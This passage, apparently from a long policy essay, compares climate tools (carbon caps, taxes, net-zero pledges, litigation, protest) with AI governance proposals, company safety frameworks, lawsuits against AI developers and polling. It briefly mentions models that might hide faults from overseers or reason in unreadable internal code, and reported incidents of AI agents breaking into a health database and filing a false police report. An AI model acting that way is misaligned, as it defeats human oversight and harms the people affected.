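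The multiplier is the best part of the scheme, because it would reward a developer for safety without dictating methods, but it is also the easiest part to corrupt. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a related measure that scales a model's training compute by how independently the model acts and how many systems it can reach. Both proposals borrow from banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier assets. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those rules treated top-rated mortgage securities as low-risk, so banks bought huge quantities of them. A developer would have at least as much reason to look safe to whoever sets its multiplier, and the evaluators would have far less data to work with than bank regulators have on mortgages.

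Trading is also a problem because units of compute, unlike tonnes of carbon, are not interchangeable. Ten training runs of 10 units each are probably much less dangerous than one run of 100 units that produces the world's most capable model, yet both need 100 permits. Trade would tend to move permits towards the largest run, since the developer with the most to gain would bid highest. Perhaps a dozen companies train frontier models, compared with thousands of participants in the EU's carbon market, so a rich company could buy permits just to keep its rivals out. Limiting the size of any single run would address the danger more directly and would not require a market.

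At the pace of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues cited, tenfold every two years, a regulator would have to cut a compute cap by 68% a year to hold AI capability steady. By comparison, the EU's carbon cap falls each year by 4.3% of its baseline.

A price on compute would probably speed this up. A carbon price is meant to push companies to produce the same goods with less carbon, and a compute price would likewise push them to build the same models with less compute. But the methods they found would also help anyone who wants to build a dangerous model without a permit. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) argues that American export controls pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to find more efficient designs, and so to match leading models at a fraction of the cost, though the paper doesn't treat this as a problem.

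Weitzman's formula gives some support for limiting training compute rather than taxing it. If danger rises steeply once a model passes some level of ability, b is large and a firm limit is safer than a tax. A developer that expects to dominate a huge market might pay almost any tax and train the model anyway. But the formula applies when the regulated quantity itself causes the harm, and training compute is "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024).

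### Charging for use

Bornstein and Bedi's own scheme leaves training alone, because they think a cap on it would damage research. They would cap the power that companies use for inference, the running of finished models for customers. Their aims are to reduce energy use and to help smaller firms compete. Each company would receive free allowances by a formula that existing carbon markets use for factories:

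allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power a reasonably efficient company needs for each. With an output of 100, a benchmark of 2 and a factor of 1, a company would get 200 allowances. If it needed only 1.6 for each operation, it would have 40 to sell. If it needed 2.5, it would have to buy 50. Bornstein and Bedi would make the allowances free because they fear "AI leakage", in which companies move abroad to avoid paying.

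The proposal also includes a proof that companies would use less compute under the scheme. In its model, a company weighs better performance against a cost of *a* per operation. Trading adds the permit price *b*, since every operation uses up a permit that the company could have sold, and the higher cost leads the company to choose fewer operations. The algebra is correct, but the model treats a company's allowance as fixed, when under the scheme's formula it grows with output. A company that performs more operations this year will therefore get more free allowances later, which weakens the incentive to cut back and leaves the total without a real cap. The scheme would reward efficient chips and data centres, but it would not stop AI from using more power overall.

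In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax for yet another purpose. They worry that AI will replace workers, whose wages supply much of governments' tax revenue. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers charge customers by the token. The tax would be a percentage of that charge. Only final customers would pay it, and it would go to the customer's country, so countries without data centres would get a share.

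The companies that run the computers would check the bills. They would first count tokens from outside, then fall back on a standard rate for that type of model, and inspect the model's inner workings only if both methods failed. Irwin and colleagues expect a tax on operations to be just as easy to audit but worse for innovation, because it would also fall on research. Speakers of languages that need more tokens for the same sentence already pay more for the same answer, and they would pay more tax too unless governments adjusted the rates. People who run downloaded models on their own machines buy no tokens, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

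Opponents think such taxes would hold back a technology that makes people richer. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* quotes a Brookings study that compares taxing AI computing to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. The objection is fair against taxes on computing in general but weaker against a small charge on final use, since most countries already tax what consumers buy. Neither a token tax nor a cap on inference would do much about dangerous models, because a company could train one without selling any tokens.

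### The permit market in "AI 2040: Plan A"

Permits also appear in the most detailed published plan for slowing AI down, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres each side can inspect. They raise the permitted level of AI capability in steps, stopping in the mid-2030s at that of the best human experts. Those systems then spend years researching how to make more capable AI safe. Developers must publish their research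 methods, so nobody gains much from a secret lead. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since signing.

The permit market comes later. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo says it isn't one of the plan's core principles. Once AI systems and robots can do most jobs, the economy grows so fast that governments fear the consequences. They cap the number of new chips and robots, which holds growth to about one doubling a year, and they auction the permits. The money goes to citizens as a dividend, which matters because only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

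The AI Futures Project thus relies on inspection and limits for dangerous models, and uses permits to slow growth and share the gains. That division suits the two tools quite well, because a slightly wrong growth rate does limited harm and the chips and robots are roughly interchangeable. The dividend might also win over voters where Canada's rebate failed, if only because nobody could overlook it. But people who lived on permit revenue would have a strong reason to vote for selling more permits.

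Critics have mostly attacked the deal underlying the plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared fear of AI doesn't settle who keeps the lead. The plan gives China access to American methods, which makes it attractive to Beijing but probably unacceptable to Washington. He adds that much of the equipment for inspecting data centres does not exist yet, and that by the project's own estimate, the deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or weakening badly within ten years. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, points out that the plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need large amounts of compute. If small clusters become enough, inspectors will be monitoring the wrong sites. A member of the project, replying to readers of Zvi's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, estimated a chance of around 10%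 that a secret project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040.

The permits might also have to cover more kinds of chip over time. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Alexander's blog, the plan exempts ordinary consumer chips at first. If their production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level, governments might have to cap them too, or require designs that can't train AI. A carbon market can ignore small emitters with little harm, but enough consumer chips might together form a hidden data centre.

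Kokotajlo and his colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and he defends the plan as less bad than the alternatives. They give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. The permit market is sensibly designed, but it could start only after governments had solved the much harder problem of inspecting each other's chips.

### Could safety research do what solar did?

Solar power spread because it became the cheaper way to get the same electricity, so buyers didn't need to care about the climate to choose it. If safe AI were also the cheaper or better product, developers would choose it without a treaty or a permit.

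This has already happened in a few cases. In 2022 OpenAI researchers trained a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method that safety researchers had helped to develop. People preferred its answers to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. Filters that block dangerous requests have also come to need less computing. One that Anthropic described in early 2025 added about 24% to the computing needed to run its model, and a version published a year later added about 1%, a steeper fall than solar prices have had in any one year.

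Both examples concern something developers can test straight away. A solar engineer knows within minutes how much power a new panel produces, and a filter's designer can count how many attacks get through. Kokotajlo mainly worries about faults that a capable model might hide until it was too late to correct them. Researchers can't improve steadily at preventing a failure they can't observe, so the most important part of safety may have no learning curve.

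Some safety measures may always add to the cost of AI. Kokotajlo compares them with seat belts and airbags, which make every car a little more expensive. Today's leading models mostly reason in words that people can read, which gives overseers a chance to notice a bad plan. In his illustration, a model that reasoned in its own internal code might be five times as efficient. Research could narrow that gap, but developers in a race would be tempted to use the less safe design as long as any gap remained. By contrast, once solar panels became cheaper than coal, competition pushed power companies towards them.

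Safety research is still a natural candidate for subsidies, for the reason Acemoglu and colleagues gave for clean technology. A company that funds it bears the whole cost, but its rivals can copy the published results. The pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, thinks Plan A includes too little on how to reward such work, although the plan can succeed only if the research does.

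Compute may be the most useful subsidy, because safety researchers compete for the same chips as everyone else at a lab. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines which other uses should give up compute for safety. It models a lab that initially devotes 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety, and faces a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received in that time, and the lab spends the extra safety compute early, the chance falls to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Spending early helps more because each safety discovery reduces risk from then on.

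Taking the compute from capability research instead would also slow the lab down. Gan finds this the better source when the lab uses most of its compute for research. By its own 2026 accounts, one leading lab spends at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers, which is enough to make capability research the better source. The risk figures are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and so is the idea that more compute reliably produces more safety. The model can therefore help decide where to take the compute from, but it can't show that the safety research will succeed.

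Governments could raise the money by taxing compute. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. A modest tax would work better for this purpose than for stopping a dangerous training run, because it would only have to raise revenue.

Governments could also copy the German law more closely. They buy a lot of software, and could promise to pay extra for any model that passed a demanding safety test, which would give developers a market to compete for. Germany's guarantee worked because a meter could count the kilowatt-hours. Governments could already write a similar contract for resistance to misuse or security against theft. But nobody has a good enough test for hidden aims, so the first money should go to building one. Until it exists, governments will need limits that don't depend on it.

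## Can company pledges and lawsuits do what treaties have not?

Thousands of companies have set voluntary climate targets, and campaigners have sued companies and governments they think do too little. AI developers have made voluntary promises too, and in 2026 they began to face similar lawsuits.

### What a net-zero pledge covers

A company that pledges net zero usually promises to reach it by 2050. The pledge's effect depends heavily on which emissions the company counts. Scope 1 emissions come from its own boilers and vehicles, scope 2 from generating the electricity it buys, and scope 3 from its suppliers and from customers using its products. Most of an oil company's emissions are scope 3, because its customers burn the oil.

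Many companies also rely on offsets, which are credits for emissions cuts or removals that someone else makes. A company might pay a landowner not to fell a forest. Offsets have the same weakness as Kyoto's project credits, because the landowner might have kept the forest anyway. Benedict Probst and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of projects that had produced about a fifth of all credits issued, and estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real cuts.

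Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* found net-zero targets at 1,245 of the world's 2,000 or so largest listed companies, up from 417 in December 2020. Of the 1,245, 860 had a plan for meeting their target. The group's *Intent to integrity* found that in June 2023 only 4% of company pledges met the minimum criteria of the UN's Race to Zero campaign, a stricter test than having a plan, and only 37% fully covered scope 3 (value-chain) emissions. The group reported modest progress by 2025.

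### How a target gets approved

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a British charity, checks companies' targets against the cuts needed to limit warming. A company submits its emissions data and a proposed target, pays a fee, and waits for the charity's subsidiary to approve the target or send it back. Under the standard introduced in 2021, the usual minimum for scopes 1 and 2 is:

required cut = 4.2% × emissions in the base year × number of years

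A company that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020 would have to cut its emissions to 58,000 tonnes or less by 2030. It would also need a target for scope 3 emissions if they made up 40% or more of its total. By 2050 it would have to cut at least 90% of its emissions and remove the rest from the air. It could not count offsets toward any of these cuts.

More than 10,000 companies had approved emissions targets by January 2026, according to SBTi (2026). Approval shows that a target is steep enough, but not that the company is meeting it. Anders Bjørn and colleagues (2022) studied 115 companies with approved targets, which reported that their emissions from bought energy had fallen by 31% in four years. Much of that fall came from buying certificates for renewable power generated elsewhere, which often doesn't lead to new wind or solar farms. Without the certificates, the fall was about 10%.

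The charity released a new version of its standard in June 2026. *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, calls it more pragmatic, with more ways to reduce emissions in supply chains. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) warns that the extra flexibility may make it hard to tell an ambitious target from one that meets only the basic requirements. The institute also regrets that companies still don't have to match their electricity use to clean power hour by hour, a requirement that would have closed much of the gap Bjørn's team found.

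### Do companies that pledge emit less?

Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk found that companies cut emissions after making a commitment, but that companies with low emissions were more likely to commit. The companies that pledge may therefore mostly be ones that would have cut emissions anyway. Shirley Lu and two colleagues (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets were due in 2020. About 60% met them, 9% missed them, and 31% stopped mentioning them. The press reported on only three of the companies that missed their targets.

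The banks' pledges fared worst. In 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero. Membership later passed 140. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that members didn't pull back from polluting industries any more than other banks, and that their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets. Republican officials in the United States accused such alliances of illegal collusion. The six largest American banks left within about a month around the start of 2025, large British and Swiss banks followed, and the remaining members voted to close the alliance that October.

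Companies face more legal risk when they mislead customers, for example by greenwashing, which means making a product or company look better for the environment than it is. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Walmart and Kohl's of selling rayon as environmentally friendly bamboo, although turning bamboo into rayon requires toxic chemicals. Together the two retailers paid $5.5 million. The FTC had to show that the claims were misleading, which is much easier than showing that a particular product had harmed the environment.

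### AI companies' promises

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised that before the Paris summit the following February they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic had published the first in 2023, and Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. These companies include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Zhipu signed in Seoul but had not published a framework by the deadline.

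No outside body approves these frameworks the way the SBTi approves climate targets, and companies mostly judge their own compliance. Anthropic has a third party check each year whether it followed its main procedures. But it requires outside review of a risk assessment only when the model is extremely capable and the company has redacted much of the published assessment.

Anthropic's original policy promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it fell behind on safeguards. It carried out the first expensive step in May 2025, adding filters and security against chemical and biological misuse. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the implied promise to pause.

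Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and one long laboratory trial finished only after stronger models were available. Second, governments had shifted their focus from safety to competitiveness. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone, since the research group RAND judged that the strictest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

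Anthropic has replaced the promise to pause with a public list of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and a public report on overall risk every three to six months. It kept its existing safeguards and moved several stronger ones to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now think no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. They point out that a footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals had weaker ones, though the company had let people believe the promise was firm. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed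 a threshold. They argue persuasively for honesty, but in doing so they concede the critics' main point. The promise to pause mattered only if Anthropic would keep it when rivals carried on, and the company withdrew it before facing that test.

The frameworks influenced legislation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change, so the law enforces whatever the company currently promises.

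### Suing governments and oil companies

By the end of 2024 people had filed almost 3,000 climate cases worldwide. Those below tested different legal theories.

| Case | Legal theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urgenda v. Netherlands, 2013–2019 | The state must protect its citizens under Dutch law and European human rights law | The state had to cut emissions to 25% below 1990 levels by 2020 |
| Milieudefensie v. Shell, 2019–2024 | A company owes the public a duty of care under Dutch civil law | A court ordered a 45% cut by 2030; an appeal court removed the figure but kept the duty |
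| KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland, 2020–2024 | The right to private and family life includes protection from climate harm | The European Court of Human Rights found a violation but set no target |
| Lliuya v. RWE, 2015–2025 | A polluter must pay its share of protecting a threatened property | The claimant lost, but the court accepted the principle |
| American states and cities v. oil companies, since 2017 | Deceiving consumers and creating a public nuisance | Years of argument over whether state courts may hear the cases |

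In Urgenda, the judges based their emissions target on a 2007 IPCC finding that rich countries needed to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 to hold warming to about 2°C. The Dutch government closed one coal plant early and limited the others. The pandemic and a mild winter helped bring emissions to about 25% below 1990 levels in 2020, but emissions rose slightly above the limit again the next year.

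KlimaSeniorinnen is an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who are especially likely to die in heatwaves. Switzerland argued that its emissions were too small to matter. The court replied that the women only had to prove that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that they would have prevented it. The Swiss parliament then declared that the country was already doing enough.

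In July 2025 the International Court of Justice extended this reasoning to every state. It advised unanimously that states must use "due diligence" to prevent serious harm to the climate, under customary law as well as treaties, so leaving the Paris Agreement doesn't end the duty. A state that fails to control emissions, for instance by licensing or subsidizing fossil fuels, may owe compensation if the claimant can show a sufficiently direct causal link between that failure and the harm. The opinion is not binding, but in January 2026 a court in The Hague drew on it and on KlimaSeniorinnen to find that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The court ordered the government to set binding national targets within 18 months. Vanuatu, which led the campaign for the opinion, drafted a UN resolution to put it into practice, and the United States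 lobbied against the resolution.

Suits against oil companies are harder to win. American plaintiffs rely partly on evidence that the companies' own scientists forecast warming accurately. The companies answer that only federal law can govern emissions that cross borders, and in early 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to consider that argument in a case from Boulder, Colorado.

### Linking an emitter to a harm

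To connect emissions to a particular heatwave, scientists use climate models to compare how often such an event happens now with how often it would happen without human-caused warming:

share of the risk due to warming = 1 − (chance without warming ÷ chance now)

If a heatwave has a 10% chance each year now and would have had a 2% chance without warming, warming accounts for 80% of the risk. To isolate one company's contribution, researchers rerun the model without its emissions. Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin (2025) did this for Chevron, then used past data on heat and economic output to estimate that its emissions caused $791 billion to $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020.

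The wide range comes mostly from the economic steps, since the physics is more certain. The method also can't determine how to divide blame between the company that sold the fuel and the driver who burned it. Claimants still have to prove that they are in danger themselves. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German power company RWE for about 0.5% of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, in line with RWE's share of historical emissions. He lost because the court's expert put the chance of a flood reaching his house at about 1% over 30 years.

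Nobody has a good estimate of how much climate litigation has reduced emissions. Its clearest effects are on policy. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2021 that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to younger people, and within weeks the government moved its net-zero date from 2050 to 2045. Misato Sato and colleagues (2024) studied 108 climate suits against companies and found that a new filing or an unfavourable ruling lowered the company's share price by 0.4% on average, which is too little to change an oil company's plans.

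### AI in court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law that bans unlawful and unfair business practices. The complaint argues that the companies have created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or property. It cites the July break-in at Hugging Face and later incidents, including one in which an AI agent got into an Australian government health database and another in which an agent sent Philadelphia police a false report.

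The law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits therefore say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Australasian Lawyer, *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*, 2026). California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

State governments have brought narrower cases. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June over harm to children. In September Florida asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Florida's request may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI was also dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face incident.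 In October eight more states sued and asked for an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values.

AI companies have also been sued for allegedly agreeing to slow down. In September, users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The banks' climate alliance faced a similar accusation. Companies that say they can't slow down alone therefore take a legal risk if they agree to do it together, unless a government tells them to.

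The FTC is using the law it used against Walmart and Kohl's, which covers unfair as well as deceptive conduct. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models. The commission could act against a company that advertised safeguards it didn't have, but a company can reduce this risk by promising less.

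### Duty, causation and remedy

A duty should be easier to establish against AI companies than against oil companies in one respect. Oil plaintiffs had to search archives to show that executives foresaw the danger, whereas the nonprofits can quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. But such public warnings also make it harder to prove that a company deceived the public about the risk. The human rights cases offer little help because they bind governments, not companies.

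Causation is easier to prove when the harm has already happened. Computer logs can trace a break-in to one company's model, which is a much more direct link than RWE's half a per cent share of historical emissions. For a future catastrophe, there is no data to put into the attribution formula. Amodei's 25% is a personal judgement, and no model can calculate how much one more training run would add to it. A judge could accept that the July incident was a nuisance and still find it too limited to justify stopping a whole industry.

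The remedy is probably the hardest part. The Dutch judges could order a 25% cut because the IPCC had published a figure and the government already counted its emissions. Neither of the scientific panels on AI has published a comparable limit, and nobody can test whether a model shares human values. In the Shell case, the appeal court doubted that ordering one company to sell less oil would reduce emissions, because others would sell it instead. That objection is weaker here because the five defendants build the strongest public models, but Chinese developers are only months behind and a California court can't stop them. Florida's request for outside oversight is more practical, because a judge can check whether inspectors have been let in.

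## What have warnings and protest done to public support?

Politicians can more easily ignore a scientific panel or a lawsuit when voters don't care about the problem, so campaigners have spent decades trying to make people care about climate change. In the United States, they have won over most Democrats but lost most Republicans.

### How warming became a party question

In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human pollution was the main cause of rising temperatures. By March 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, and the gap had grown from 20 points to 62. The share of Americans who worry a great deal about warming is 44%, near its record high, but the parties have moved in opposite directions. Among Democrats the share has averaged 69% since 2017, up from 49% in the eight years before. Among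 Republicans it has fallen to 6%, the lowest Gallup has measured.

The parties also disagree about policy. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans want the federal government to do more, and that the gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade the Pew Research Center has been asking.

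Most other countries have not split this way. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2018) surveyed people in 25 countries and found that conservatism was linked to doubt about climate science most strongly in the United States, and only weakly in most countries. In Britain, 82% of people called climate change an important issue in 2023, as did 74% of those who had voted Conservative, according to *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026). The House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 by 463 votes to 3. But in 2025 the Conservative leader promised to repeal it, so British agreement may not last.

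### Leaders, doubters and unwelcome remedies

One explanation is that voters take their opinions from politicians they trust. Big Think's *Gallup Analysis* recounts that the sociologist Riley Dunlap read Gallup's data this way. The timing fits, since the Republican candidate for president in 2008, John McCain, campaigned for cap-and-trade, but within two years most of his party's leaders opposed it. Robert Brulle and colleagues (2012) tracked American concern from 2002 to 2010 and found that it followed politicians' statements and votes, and the state of the economy, while extreme weather had no clear effect.

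Voters may also react against the other side's leaders. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2018) studied about 8,000 news stories and found that Democrats' messages on climate were more common and more consistent than Republicans'. Republican voters may therefore have learned that climate was a Democratic cause before their own leaders settled on a position.

A second explanation is organized doubt, which the fossil fuel industry was already spreading in 1989. This explanation is hard to separate from the first because the industry also gave money to politicians, who then repeated its arguments.

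The third explanation is that people deny a problem when they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) showed Americans a forecast of human-caused warming, along with a remedy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, and 55% did when it was free-market technology. Democrats' answers hardly changed. The experiment was small, and dislike of the remedy can't explain the timing alone, because Kyoto had already made regulation the obvious remedy by 2001, when half of Republicans still accepted the science. Party cues explain the timing best, though doubt and dislike of regulation probably both contributed to the leaders' change of mind.

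### Can a message change minds?

Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, so campaigners have tried telling them. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. Among some 10,500 participants, the message corrected their estimates and slightly raised belief and worry, but it did not directly increase support for public action.

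Other messages do about as well. A test of the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans found that six changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy* reports that the most successful message combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates meant to undermine it. An appeal to protect the purity of American land also did well. ScienceUpFirst calls that appeal's effect large, which overstates a change of a few percentage points. The messages worked about equally well in both parties, but none got people to donate more to environmental causes.

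The biggest comparison tested 11 messages and exercises, proposed by experts, in 63 countries. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* describes how 258 researchers gathered data from 59,508 eligible participants in 2022 and 2023. They measured action by having participants do a tedious task that paid for real trees. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports that a different message or exercise worked best for almost every outcome.

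| Outcome | What worked best | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making its effects feel close to home | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Frightening facts | 12.1% |
| Work done to plant trees | Nothing | None |

Several of the exercises even reduced tree planting. Fear therefore seems to be an effective way to get people to share a message, but not to get them to do anything demanding.

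Hopeful messages have a better record of prompting action. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on about 31,000 Americans and measured public, political and financial support for climate causes. The approach that worked most consistently was telling people that collective action "has worked in the past, it can work again", as the lead author put it to The Stanford Daily (*Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging*, 2026). This message raised some kinds of advocacy by up to ten points and moved Republicans to take financial action such as donating. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that asking people to calculate their own carbon footprint, a tool BP first promoted, did not change their behaviour in tests.

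Most of these experiments measured people's answers minutes after a single message. Yale researchers instead ran online advertisements for a month in two competitive congressional districts, using speakers chosen to appeal to conservatives. Republicans' belief in human-caused warming rose by several points, and Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* reports that more of them also came to see the issue as personally important. But a month of advertising is short compared with the twenty years party leaders have spent sending the opposite message.

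### Do disruptive protesters help the moderates?

Some campaigners have given up on persuasion and turned to disruption. Critics fear that blocking roads makes the whole movement look extreme. Supporters hope for a positive radical flank effect, in which a disruptive group makes moderate ones look more reasonable.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both ideas in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate. In the climate experiment, about 1,650 people read about an invented group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others read that it damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. The researchers separately varied the group's aim, from ending the use of fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years to ending all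 fossil fuel use within one year. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

Radical tactics greatly reduced support for the group that used them but increased support for the moderate group. People who had read about the stones rated their support for the moderate group at 73 out of 100, compared with 69 for those who had read about the marches, a small effect of about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical aims made no significant difference, and neither support for climate policy nor willingness to act on the environment fell. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design probably favours this result, because people read about the two groups one after the other, with the contrast fresh in mind.

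A real protest gave similar results. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But that year's COP was under way at the same time, and people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both, so the COP may explain some of the increase.

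In Germany, radical climate protests affected attitudes toward moderate activists only briefly, and the effect depended on the audience. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. In the month after heavy coverage of Last Generation, a group that blocked traffic, articles became friendlier to the school strikers of Fridays for Future. Comments also became friendlier on left-leaning news sites, but they became more hostile on right-leaning ones. This pattern disappeared over longer periods.

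### Attention, opinion and law

Disruption gets attention. Searches for terms such as "climate emergency" surged in 2019 and peaked around major protests, according to an article in *Big Issue*. Just Stop Oil wanted Britain to stop licensing new oil and gas fields. Berglund and colleagues found that newspaper articles mentioning such licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, just after the group's busiest month. Yet in a small survey that July, only 17 out of 250 people could state the group's demand, though 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil. The *Daily Mail*, which covered the group most, called its members "eco-zealots" in nearly a third of its articles about them.

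The protests had almost no effect on public opinion. Only 16% of the public liked the group, but concern about climate change stayed high. Opinion did turn against a ban on new licences in mid-2023. Conservative voters accounted for most of that shift, and they were probably following their own government, which was defending new licences at the time. By early 2025 the public favoured a ban again. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes similar results from two experiments, in Australia and Britain, in which extreme tactics put people off the activists but not the cause.

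The effect on policy is harder to judge. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced an end to its disruptive protests and claimed victory because the new Labour government had adopted a ban on new licences. Labour had promised the ban while in opposition, and nobody can tell whether it would have made that promise without the protests. The clearest legal consequences were for protesters. Conservative ministers cited the group to justify tougher protest laws, and in July 2024 a court jailed five of its members for four to five years each.

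### Americans are worried about AI, for now in both parties

In June 2025 Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Worry has since grown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% would require independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 21% of respondents put AI among their top five priorities for government, triple the share ten months earlier, though 61% chose the cost of living.

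The size of the party gap depends on the question. A poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found a small gap, the Star-Telegram reported. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from the polling centre AP-NORC, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) show wider ones.

| Share who say so | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
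|---|---|---|---|
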